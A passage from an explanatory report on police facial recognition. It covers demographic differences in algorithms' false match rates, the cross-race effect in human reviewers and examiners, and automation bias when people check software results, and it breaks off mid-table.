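The four algorithms had similar accuracy, but some produced lookalikes that were harder for people to reject. In the strictest band, sensitivity ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across the algorithms. The published figures imply false acceptance rates of about 29% for the algorithm with the hardest pairs and 17% for the two with the lowest rates. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors, as well as how many errors it makes. The idea is sensible, but each algorithm contributed only three pairs to each band, so one or two unusually similar pairs could account for much of the difference. Showing the same three pairs to 200 people does not remove that problem.

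Police reviewers probably see closer lookalikes than those in the experiment. In a gallery of a million people, the best-scoring stranger will typically score around the level reached by one pair in a million, the upper edge of the hardest band. The British national gallery holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Edakoth and colleagues had too few people in their collection to find lookalikes that rare, and they expect reviewers would do worse with them. Security camera images would also be poorer than the experiment's photographs, and a police reviewer often has to go through a whole list instead of one pair. Training might offset some of this, though tests of trained staff on candidate lists have also found many errors.

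The experiment could have measured the cross-race effect on real software output, because Black and white volunteers judged the same photographs. Edakoth and colleagues recorded the race of the 801 volunteers (349 Black, 250 white and 201 from other groups) but did not report how each group performed with faces of each race. The experiment also used only 39 different pairs, so even a clear result might not apply to other faces. The 21% is an average over reviewers and faces of several races, so it does not show how much the figure would rise for a reviewer and a candidate of different races.

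### Which groups the software mismatches most

The software's own errors vary by race. *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues, 2010) compared a combination of eight algorithms from Western countries with a combination of six from East Asia. Under conditions like those of security work, the Western combination did better with white faces and the East Asian one with East Asian faces. This resembles the cross-race effect in people, and the cause is probably similar. Developers train an algorithm on large collections of faces, and it may be worse at telling apart people from a group with few examples in the collection.

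By 2019 the software was much more accurate, but the differences remained. In *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019) tested four algorithms on white and East Asian faces. All four needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces to keep false matches as rare as for white faces. The gap between the groups widened as the pairs became more difficult. The same year, NIST reported that, across a much larger set of algorithms, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe.

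These differences matter because a search system normally applies one threshold to everybody and cannot adjust it to the person in the probe. If strangers in one group tend to score higher against each other, more of them will exceed the threshold.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the algorithm, according to NIST's latest figures, from December 2025. NIST ran searches for people who were not in the gallery, using region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced a false match about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women, and searches for West African women did so about 19 times as often. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

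Part of those differences comes from the gallery, which held about 94,000 East Asian women but fewer than 11,000 West African women. A group with more people in the gallery has more chances of a false match. When NIST adjusted for group size, the false match rate for West African women was about 60 times the Eastern European rate with one algorithm and about four times with another.

Sex and age can add to the effect of race. In one NIST example, an algorithm set to a single threshold falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. NIST reports that with current software, false matches are generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, though some algorithms are exceptions. Some developers have reduced the gaps since 2019.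 NIST advises users to find out how their algorithm behaves and to set the threshold for the group with the highest rate of false matches.

A single false match rate can understate how often the software confuses similar people, especially if the tester calculated it from random pairs. Many of those pairs differ in race or sex, so the software can easily tell the two people apart. Vemury and colleagues estimate that a rate of one in 1,000 across all pairs could be closer to one in ten among people who share a race, sex and age.

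### The British national search tool

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm that British police were using to search the Police National Database. The laboratory recruited 401 people, mainly actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for their photographs in a gallery of about 180,000 custody pictures. Black, Asian and white men and women each made up about a sixth of the gallery, so no group had many more potential lookalikes than another.

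When the person was in the gallery and the testers set no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The test photographs were generally good, so police should not expect the same result from a blurred security camera image. The race differences appeared when the person was not in the gallery and the testers applied a threshold. The table shows how often those searches returned at least one wrong person, and how often the software found people who were in the gallery.

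| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned: white | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. At 0.70, it was about four times the white rate, although far more people of every race were wrongly returned. The larger ratio is less certain because the white rate at 0.80 is based on so few errors that its margin of uncertainty is as large as the rate itself.

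The software returned a wrong person far more often in searches for Black women than in searches for Black men. At a threshold of 0.80, this happened in 9.9% of searches for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and none for white men. At 0.70, the rates were 71.6% for Black women, 26.8% for Black men and 8.4% for white men. An average for "Black people" therefore overstates the software's error rate for Black men and understates it for Black women.

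A threshold of 0.90 eliminated the wrong candidates in this test, but the software then missed 8% of all the people it should have found, and 13% of the Black people. A police force that wants leads therefore has a reason to prefer a lower threshold. Wilding and Boffey reported that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, said it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would test it in early 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

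If police search without a threshold, every list is full, so the difference in false match rates no longer affects how many wrong candidates the reviewer sees. Most people on the list are still from the same group as the probe. The National Physical Laboratory found that if police searched for each of the six groups equally often, the top candidates would be spread fairly evenly across them, from 13% white men to 20% Black women. Police do not search for each group equally often, and the laboratory concluded that whom they search for can affect the balance of the candidates more than algorithmic bias does. It did not test how well operators reject the wrong candidates.

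### How software and reviewer errors multiply

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out how a false match rate for single pairs translates into false matches in a search. If the gallery holds N people and the person in the probe is not one of them, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

which is close to N × the false match rate when that product is small. To allow for differences between groups, one multiplies the number of people from each group in the gallery by the rate at which the person in the probe falsely matches members of that group, and adds up the results.

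NIST illustrates this with a hypothetical gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. In the example, women falsely match other women at a rate of one in 100,000, men falsely match other men at one in ten million, and nobody matches the opposite sex. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery then produces an average of 0.2 false matches, 25 times the 0.008 for a man who is not in it, even though the gallery has four times as many men as women. This calculation does not suit every algorithm, because some adjust their scores to keep the number of false matches steady as the gallery grows.

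The reviewer's errors come on top of these. Take a gallery of a million people and a false match rate of one in a million, which gives an average of one false candidate per search. Some searches will return none and others several, but for simplicity suppose that:

- the culprit is missing from the gallery in half of all searches, and each of those searches shows the reviewer one lookalike;
- when the culprit is in the gallery, the software shows the right photograph 90% of the time, and the reviewer sees no lookalikes;
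- reviewers accept 67% of right candidates and 21% of wrong ones, as the volunteers did with the closest lookalikes in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues.

In 1,000 searches, the culprit is in the gallery for 500. The software shows the culprit in 450 of those, and reviewers accept about 302. The other 500 searches produce 500 lookalikes, of which reviewers accept 105. About 26% of the 407 confirmed matches are therefore wrong. This share differs from the reviewers' 21% false acceptance rate because it also depends on how often the culprit was in the gallery.

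Suppose false acceptances rise to 30% when the reviewer and the candidates are of different races. Reviewers would then accept 150 lookalikes, and about 33% of confirmed matches would be wrong. This increase of nine percentage points is hypothetical. It is within the range found in ordinary matching experiments, from no difference to about 12 points, but nobody has measured the difference for lookalikes that software selected.

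The software may also have a higher false match rate for the same group. If the rate doubles, a search for a culprit who isn't in the database returns two lookalikes on average. The table assumes that reviewers judge each lookalike separately and counts every acceptance as a confirmed match.

| Lookalikes per search | False acceptance rate | Wrong matches | Right matches | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
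| 1 | 21% | 105 | 302 | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 150 | 302 | 33% |
| 2 | 21% | 210 | 302 | 41% |
| 2 | 30% | 300 | 302 | 50% |

The weaker human check alone adds 45 wrong matches, and the higher software error rate alone adds 105. Together they add 195 rather than 150, because the reviewer's higher error rate also applies to the extra lookalikes. A doubling is small compared with the gaps that NIST and the National Physical Laboratory found with some algorithms. If the algorithm had the same error rate for each group, or the search used no threshold, only the reviewer's part of the increase would remain.

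Several of the assumptions favour the police. Real searches can show lookalikes alongside the culprit, and the cross-race effect can also make reviewers miss right candidates, which would reduce correct matches. The culprit may also be in the gallery much less often than assumed. If the gallery contained the culprit in only one search in ten, about 76% of confirmed matches would be wrong even at the original 21%.

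Results from Scotland suggest that the assumed false acceptance rate is too high for that force. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, Police Scotland obtained a match or lead from 81 of 4,006 searches, or about 2%. In the example, reviewers confirm a match in about 407 of every 1,000 searches. If Scottish operators had accepted a wrong candidate in a fifth of the searches that did not return the culprit, the force would have recorded hundreds of matches. The operators may be more cautious than the volunteers, or their probe images may be too poor to support any match. But a low number of matches does not show that those matches are right. If 40 of the 81 were wrong, operators would have accepted a wrong candidate in only about 1% of searches, but about half of the people they identified would be innocent.

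## Do trained reviewers share the cross-race effect?

The false acceptance rates in those examples came from untrained volunteers. Police reviewers usually have some training, and many compare faces every day. Practice might make them better at rejecting lookalikes of any race, and it might also narrow the gap in accuracy between faces of their own race and faces of other races.

### Passport staff and their candidate lists

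When someone applies for an Australian passport, software compares the applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders, in case the person already has a passport in another name. Staff then check the candidate list, which shows the possible matches the software found. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment based on this check. It was the first published test of how people perform on candidate lists from a working system.

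For each applicant, the researchers searched more than a million passport photographs and listed the eight most similar faces, all of other people. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with the applicant's previous passport photograph, typically taken six to ten years earlier. Participants had to decide whether the applicant was on the list and, if so, pick the right face.

In the first experiment, 36 students answered correctly on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for teenagers and young adults, and 39% for children. A second experiment compared untrained people with two groups of passport staff. Everyone had 18 seconds for each of 180 lists.

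| Group | People | Training | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | None | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | Limited | 48.1% |
| Specialist examiners | 7 | Extensive | 69.1% |

Passport officers who used the software checked an average of about 60 lists a day, yet the reviewers did no better than people who had never seen the software. Half of the lists did not contain the applicant, so a person who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the reviewers. Their score means that they picked a face when the applicant was absent about four percentage points more often than they picked the right face when the applicant was present. They also sometimes picked a wrong face when the applicant was present, so more than half of the faces they picked belonged to someone else.

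Police reviewers can take longer than 18 seconds, ask a colleague or decline to decide, but they often work from poorer photographs. The years between the two photographs made applicants harder to find, but this gap cannot explain the wrong picks from lists that did not include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the close lookalikes in such a large database.

The examiners correctly rejected lists without the applicant 25 percentage points more often than the untrained group, and this is the decision that protects innocent people. When the applicant was in the list, they found the right face 18 points more often because they picked fewer wrong faces. They mistakenly said "not there" about as often as the other groups. The three groups had similar criterion scores, so the examiners were better at telling faces apart, not just more reluctant to pick anyone. There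 were only seven examiners and their scores varied widely, so the true average for examiners like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 85%.

Scores did not detectably improve with years in the job in either group of staff, even though the reviewers' time at the passport office ranged from two months to 26 years. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. Examiners had more training than reviewers, spent more of each day comparing faces and worked alongside other specialists who could correct them. They may also have been better from the start, since people who are good at comparing faces have a reason to stay in that work. The experiment cannot separate these explanations for the examiners' higher scores.

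Other reviewers may be more skilled than the Australian ones. Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) write in *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* that research consistently finds examiners better than the general public at comparing faces, and that some groups of reviewers are better too. A police department would have to test its own reviewers to know whether they are among those groups.

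Experience did not protect reviewers from the effects of long lists either. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) tested inexperienced and experienced reviewers on candidate lists of different lengths. With lists of 100 faces, both groups had lower sensitivity, with more false alarms and fewer hits. They also took longer and felt less confident. Accurate answers tended to come quickly. When the search failed, people guessed, often wrongly. Reviewers might guess more often with faces of another race if they fail to find those faces more often, but that is an extrapolation from experiments on list length.

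### Race in the passport experiment

White and colleagues had not set out to study race, but after their second experiment three judges sorted the 720 passport applicants into 587 Caucasian and 133 non-Caucasian. Participants were right on 52.3% of the lists for non-Caucasian applicants and 48.1% of those for Caucasian applicants, although earlier matching studies suggested that the non-Caucasian lists would produce more errors. Participants also picked wrong faces less often from the non-Caucasian lists, and the pattern did not differ detectably between students, reviewers and examiners.

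Trained staff may still show the cross-race effect despite this result. White and colleagues did not divide the participants by race, so some participants may have been looking at faces of their own race in the non-Caucasian lists. The two sets of lists may also have differed in difficulty. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, which gave the software a much larger pool of possible lookalikes for Caucasian applicants. A white reviewer could be worse at telling Asian faces apart and still score higher on the Asian lists if the strangers on those lists looked less like the applicant.

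It also isn't evidence that the staff had the cross-race effect, because nobody measured how much harder the Caucasian lists were. To find out, the researchers would have needed people of different races to judge the same lists, as Wang and colleagues did with pairs of photographs in York.

The result suggests that the make-up of the gallery can matter at least as much as the reviewer's weakness. In the Australian database, the two would have had opposite effects on a white reviewer's task. Faces of other races were harder to tell apart, but the database held fewer of them for the software to search. In a police gallery made up mostly of Black men, both would make that reviewer's task harder. No one has tested reviewers on lists from both kinds of gallery.

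### Examiners and faces of another race

Yates, Cavazos and Jeckeln (2024), in *Perceptual Expertise of Forensic Examiners and Reviewers*, gave examiners, reviewers and untrained people a laboratory test of face identification that included faces of the participant's own race and of another. Examiners were more accurate than untrained people on same-race faces, but the two groups performed about equally well on different-race faces.

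This suggests that the gap between own-race and other-race faces was wider for examiners than for untrained people. An advantage limited to own-race faces would widen the gap even if training had not made examiners worse with other-race faces. But examiners could show a clear advantage on one set of faces and not the other by chance, even if their underlying advantages were similar. Directly comparing the gaps in the two groups is a more demanding test and needs more people.

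The experts also lacked the time and tools they normally use in casework, as Yates, Cavazos and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Who Is That?*, an earlier version of the paper. Time matters a great deal to examiners. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) compared results from a test in which people saw each pair of faces for either two seconds or 30. Examiners outperformed students only with 30 seconds, which fits their slow, feature-by-feature method.

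Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because the examiners tested by Yates and colleagues were still better than untrained people with same-race faces. Difficulty alone does not explain it either. Examiners kept their advantage with photographs of people disguised to look like someone else, although they were not consistently better when people had disguised themselves to avoid looking like themselves. Reviewing a lookalike from a search is similar to telling apart two people who resemble each other, which the passport examiners also did well.

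Two explanations are still possible. Examiners may have learned which details to look for mainly from faces of their own race, in which case more time would not help much. Or they may need longer with a face of another race before careful comparison helps, in which case their advantage might return with their usual tools. Yates and colleagues call for tests in which professionals follow their normal procedures, which could show which explanation is right.

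The laboratory conditions may be less of a problem for a police reviewer than for an examiner. An examiner preparing evidence for court can spend hours on one comparison, but an officer who has just received a live alert cannot. A department that employs examiners for their accuracy should therefore be careful about assuming that they will keep that advantage when they make quick decisions about people of another race.

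### Super-recognisers

Some police forces use super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. They do very well on candidate lists. Towler and colleagues gave seven of them the passport test, and they scored 76%, compared with 69% for the examiners and about 46% for students. Both expert groups were so small that the difference between super-recognisers and examiners could easily be chance.

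The tests that identify super-recognisers mostly use white faces. People who pass them also tend to do better than most people with faces of other races, as the correlations among students suggested. They still seem to do worse with those faces than with faces of their own race, though the evidence for that is weaker.

In *The Limits of Super Recognition*, Bate, Bennetts and colleagues tested eight white British police officers who had qualified as super-recognisers on two tests of face memory. They compared the officers with 35 ordinary white people and 28 ordinary Asian people, most of whom had grown up in China or Singapore. The super-recognisers averaged 86% in a memory test with Chinese faces and 92% in a similar but harder test with white faces. That six-point drop did not differ significantly from the four-point drop among ordinary white participants.

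The matching test was closer to police work. Participants judged 48 pairs of photographs of Asian faces with no time limit. Five of the eight super-recognisers did significantly better than the ordinary white group, but none did significantly better than the ordinary Asian group. Bate and colleagues concluded that police gain nothing by using a white super-recogniser instead of a typical person of the same ethnicity as the face.

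Their matching data do not quite support that. The researchers compared each super-recogniser separately with the Asian group, a method with only about an even chance of detecting someone two standard deviations above the group's average. All eight scored above that average, by between 0.49 and 1.64 standard deviations. If they had been no better than typical members of the Asian group, the chance of all eight doing so would have been about 1 in 256. They were therefore probably better than the average Asian participant, though not better than the best. Practice may have helped a little, because they had taken the version of the test with white faces some months earlier.

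The eight officers also matched pairs of Arab faces and pairs of Black faces. Four clearly outperformed ordinary white people with the Arab faces, and three did so with the Black faces. Four did so when the researchers averaged the Asian, Arab and Black tests, but two of those four had not done unusually well with white faces. At least in this small group, scores with white faces poorly predicted who would do best with the others. No Arab or Black people took these tests for comparison.

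In *Super-Recognisers show an advantage for other race face identification*, Robertson, Black and colleagues tested a larger sample of 35 white super-recognisers and 360 other white volunteers. All of them matched pairs of white faces in two tests and pairs of Egyptian faces in a third.

| Group | White faces, Glasgow test | White faces, male models | Egyptian faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 97% | 89% | 94% |
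| Other volunteers | 91% | 83% | 86% |

The super-recognisers made less than half as many errors with Egyptian faces as the other volunteers did (6% compared with 14%). This is good evidence that their ability extends to faces of another race, though two of the 35 super-recognisers scored below the other volunteers' average.

It is harder to say whether the super-recognisers were worse with Egyptian faces than with white ones. They made 3% errors on the Glasgow test, 6% with the Egyptian faces and 11% with the male models, who were white and whose photographs varied much more. Because the tests differed in difficulty, there appears to be a cross-race effect when the Egyptian result is compared with the Glasgow test, but not when it is compared with the male models. Robertson and colleagues had no Egyptian participants, whose scores could have helped resolve this. They did find that Egyptian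 students in earlier research by Kokje and colleagues had scored 78% on many of the same Egyptian pairs, while a group of white students in Scotland scored 74% on the full set. This suggests a modest cross-race effect among ordinary viewers, but it is little evidence of the effect's size in super-recognisers.

The clearest evidence that super-recognisers retain the effect comes from tests of memory. Correll, Ma and Davis (2020), in *Perceptual tuning through contact?*, tested 583 white people, including 45 who met strict criteria for super-recognition in both memory and matching. In a standard memory experiment with equal numbers of Black and white faces, participants rated from 1 to 6 how sure they were that they had seen each face before.

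The published results imply that white participants as a whole rated studied faces higher than new ones, by about 3.6 points when the faces were white and 2.9 points when they were Black. For super-recognisers, the differences were about 4.2 points for white faces and 3.4 for Black faces. They remembered both groups of faces better than other people did, but the gap between white and Black faces was about the same size. They did slightly worse with Black faces than the whole sample did with white faces.

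Correll and colleagues also asked whether people need contact with another race for their skill with faces to extend to it. Among participants who had little contact with Black people, those who were better at matching white faces also remembered white faces better, but not Black faces. Among those with more contact, the better matchers remembered both better. This fits the perceptual-experience explanation of the cross-race effect. If that explanation is right, a department could hire a very skilled white reviewer who has had little contact with Black people and get little benefit from that skill when the suspect is Black.

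The contact result is provisional. It appeared only when the researchers separated matching ability from memory for faces, not when they used a combined measure of ability. Contact by itself was unrelated to the size of the cross-race effect. The study measured the effect in memory, so it is unclear whether contact matters in the same way when both photographs are in view.

### The missing test of police reviewers

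No experiment has yet shown that training or natural talent removes the cross-race effect. There is good evidence that ordinary reviewing experience does not guarantee accuracy on candidate lists, and that some examiners and super-recognisers are much better at the task. Researchers can still only infer how those specialists perform when the search results show people of another race. Police departments have no experimental grounds for treating their staff as exempt from the effect, but also no reliable figure for how many more wrong candidates those staff accept when the faces are of another race.

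Existing experiments do not directly show whether trained reviewers share the cross-race effect. White and colleagues tested professionals on real lists, but did not compare participants of different races. Edakoth and colleagues used real false matches, but tested untrained viewers and did not report results by race. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) used only Black faces in one task and only white faces in the other, so it could not separate the effect of race from the effect of the task. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, an Italian experiment from 2026, used white faces and mostly non-experts. It recommends further tests with professionals and with faces of other races.

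Researchers have also lacked a common test. Jeckeln and O'Toole (2025) reported in *Constructing the Cross-race Triad Identity Matching (CRTIM) test* that no public test existed for comparing a person's ability with own-race and other-race faces. They presented their work on one with African American and white faces.

The missing experiment would give working reviewers and examiners of several races the same candidate lists, built from false matches that police software had returned for people of several races. The participants would have their usual time and tools, and many of the lists would not contain the right person. The researchers would need many faces as well as many reviewers. If Black and white reviewers accepted wrong white candidates equally often, but white reviewers accepted wrong Black candidates more often than Black reviewers did, neither the software nor the difficulty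 of the photographs could explain the difference.

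## How the software's answer influences the reviewer

Police reviewers know that the software rated every candidate as similar to the probe, whereas the volunteers who judged real false matches for Edakoth and colleagues did not know the software's result. Many systems also show each candidate's similarity score and details such as a criminal record, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*.

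Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's answer even when it is wrong, could work in two ways. Reviewers who see the software's answer might look at the faces less carefully, which would lower their sensitivity. Or they might look just as carefully but accept less resemblance once the software has reported a match, which would lower their criterion. Making reviewers spend longer on each comparison could help with the first problem but would do little about the second, because those reviewers already see the faces as well as they can.

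### The first experiments

In 2018 Fysh and Bindemann showed people pairs of faces, each with an on-screen label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved", supposedly from face recognition software. The label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for 20%. People were most accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They followed the labels even though the researchers had told them not to, according to Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces, which would reduce people's sensitivity to whether the faces matched.

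Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that explanation with 376 volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces. The rest judged 12 difficult pairs, half of which showed the same person. Some volunteers saw no labels. Others saw a label on every pair and believed it came from either a computer or another person. Each pair was labeled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

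| Label | Hits | False acceptances | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed the volunteers' criterion, so they needed less resemblance to accept a pair as a match when it was labelled "same person" than when it was labelled "different people". Sensitivity was slightly lower with "same person" labels, but the difference was within the margin of error, and a second measure of sensitivity, based on the volunteers' certainty ratings, hardly changed. Howard and colleagues concluded that the volunteers had looked at the faces as carefully as before.

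For police work, the most relevant comparison is between "same person" and no label, because a candidate list contains only faces the software picked out as similar. False acceptances rose from 19% with no label to 25% with "same person", but this increase is less certain than the difference between the two labels because the margins of error for the criterion overlap.

The labels had the same effect whether volunteers thought they came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%). The bias may therefore also affect later checks, because in both New York and Britain, the colleagues who look at a comparison after the first reviewer already know that someone has found a match.

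### Accurate software and the people who check it

The labels in these first experiments were wrong far more often than good software would be. Following accurate answers improves a person's results, even if the person gets no better at telling faces apart. At the rates in the table, volunteers with random labels had a sensitivity of about 1.30 across all the pairs. If the labels had been right 90% of the time and the volunteers had relied on them to the same degree, they would have accepted about 71% of same-person pairs and 18% of different-person pairs. Their sensitivity would have risen to about 1.49, and all of the improvement would have come from the software. A rise in sensitivity therefore doesn't show that people have avoided automation bias.

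*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments with volunteers in the UK. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 either with or without the software's answers. The answers came from a real algorithm that had judged every pair correctly, but the researchers reversed some answers to create mistakes. The table shows the results for people who received the answers.

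| What people knew about the software | Software alone | People alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answers and accuracy | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Its answers, accuracy and similarity scores | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Its answers and accuracy | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Its answers only | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Its answers and accuracy (mistakes on easy pairs) | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
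| Its answers and accuracy (mistakes on hard pairs) | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Its answers and accuracy | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Its answers only | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Accurate software raised people's scores by roughly seven to ten percentage points, but people using it always did worse than the software alone. In the first experiment, the software was wrong about two of the 84 pairs, while people using it were wrong about 14 on average. Even if they accepted both of its mistakes, they must also have overturned about 12 of its correct answers.

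Participants also accepted the software's mistakes. When the software in that experiment wrongly labelled two people as the same person, accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 points, compared with about three points in a group that had no help. Only two pairs contributed to that figure. In the last experiment, though, the researchers reversed the software's answers on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly on their own. Those mistakes should have been easy to catch, but accuracy still fell.

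Poor software did not make people perform worse, even when the researchers had told them only that it would usually be right. People could apparently tell whether the software was good overall, but they could not identify which of its answers were wrong.

Carragher and Hancock also found that people became more willing to answer "same" as the session went on. This happened with and without the software's help, so the long run of comparisons probably caused it. A police reviewer might become less cautious over a shift for the same reason.

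Trusting the software appears to make reviewers less likely to reject its correct answers but more likely to accept its wrong ones. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 Americans with software that was right about 95% of the pairs. The software's help raised average accuracy from 82% to 91%. The 130 people who said they trusted the software typically gained 10 points, and the 30 who did not gained about six. But when the software was wrong, those who trusted it gave the wrong answer 47% of the time, compared with 34% for the others. Without seeing the software's answer, both groups had been wrong on about 22% of such pairs. Each person saw only two of the software's mistakes, so the difference between the groups is tentative.

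Trust also grew with use. Of the 30 people who did not trust the software beforehand, 14 said afterwards that it had helped them. If police reviewers respond the same way, working with good software every day could make them less likely to catch its occasional mistakes.

A person's overall score does not show whether they are catching the software's mistakes. In the same experiment, 37 people scored exactly 95% with the software's help, the same as the software alone. Eight of them had accepted all of its answers, so their review changed nothing. Another eight had corrected both of its mistakes but also overturned two correct answers. Some people can use the software well, since 15 of the 160 participants got every pair right. Those 15 tended to be good at matching faces already.

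### Whether the check is worth its errors

If software is right more often than the person checking it, human review can make the final result less accurate than the software alone. Carragher and Hancock describe the human operator as the limiting factor in their experiments. The usual reply is that review exists to catch rare but serious false matches, so overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Overall accuracy gives the same weight to a lost lead as to a match to an innocent person.

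Whether that reply succeeds depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose it reports 1,000 matches, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and reviewers respond as volunteers did to the label "same person", accepting 72% of the right matches and 25% of the wrong ones. They would reject 75 wrong matches, reducing the number of innocent people matched from 100 to 25. But they would also reject 252 right matches, and accuracy would fall from 90% to about 72%. This trade is worthwhile if wrongly accepting a match does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one.

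If only ten of the 1,000 matches were wrong, the same reviewers would reject about 277 right matches to stop seven or eight wrong ones. The check would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong match did at least about 37 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could still be a reasonable judgement where a match is likely to lead to an arrest, but a department could not justify the check just because it catches some mistakes. It would need reviewers who reject wrong matches without also rejecting so many right ones.

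*A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, by Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, provides some support for human review. The researchers showed each of 543 pairs to three people, one Asian, one Black and one white, who did not see the answers from two face recognition algorithms. Averaging the three people's answers rarely produced a false match, but individuals were less dependable. On pairs the algorithms had misjudged, people agreed with one another no more often than by chance, so the outcome of a single review could depend heavily on who did it.

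The comparison with software alone also applies better to a passport gate than to many police searches. A police search run without a threshold only returns a list of candidates, so a reviewer has to decide whether any of them match.

### Rare mismatches and similarity scores

Most travellers carry their own passports, so staff who check them rarely see an impostor. Mismatches are easier to miss when they are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2014 experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of the mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were.

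Mueller and colleagues tested how well people spot rare mismatches when software helps them. Of the 160 pairs of men's faces in the study, 16 showed different people. The faces were 54% white, 21% Asian, 14% Black and 11% mixed or other, proportions based on London's population. The participants lived in London, and fewer than half described themselves as white. They judged each pair first without help and then again with the result from a real algorithm. The algorithm made no mistakes on these faces, and the researchers told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

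One group of 54 people saw the software's similarity scores, and another group of 56 saw only its verdict of "match" or "mismatch". Nobody scored 100%, although anyone could have by always following the software. Sensitivity improved by about the same amount in both groups, but the people who saw only the verdict had a lower criterion for calling a pair a match and missed more of the mismatches. They also became overconfident about pairs whose scores were close to the threshold. The people who saw the scores changed their confidence less on these pairs.

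The verdicts may not have caused the lower criterion. A third group of 111 people judged the same faces without seeing the software's results and were not reliably more cautious than the people who saw only verdicts. Seeing one matching pair after another could have made both groups readier to answer "same", while the scores may have kept the first group more cautious. Because the software made no mistakes, the experiment could not measure how often people would have accepted a wrong answer from it.

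In a police search without a threshold, nearly all the candidates are wrong. Reviewers may become used to answering "different", which would protect innocent people but cause the police to miss some offenders. The passport pattern seems more likely where a search with a high threshold returns a single face that is usually right. A reviewer who has confirmed a long run of correct matches would be poorly prepared to notice a wrong one.

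Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the similarity score, but researchers who have studied bias in forensic comparison often recommend hiding it, at least until the reviewer has made a decision. An experiment that simulated a police search helps explain their concern.

### Scores and criminal records on a candidate list

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which 149 U.S. residents recruited online played forensic examiners in two tasks. In each task, they compared a security camera image from a real investigation with three candidates that facial recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers had found the candidates through online image searches, choosing people who looked similar but were presumably innocent, so picking any of them was a false acceptance.

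In the first task all the faces were of white men, and the researchers randomly gave the three candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the second all the faces were of Black men, and the researchers randomly gave each candidate a biographical detail. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. With no time limit, participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the probe, then picked one or answered "none of them".

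| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those picked |
|---|---|---|
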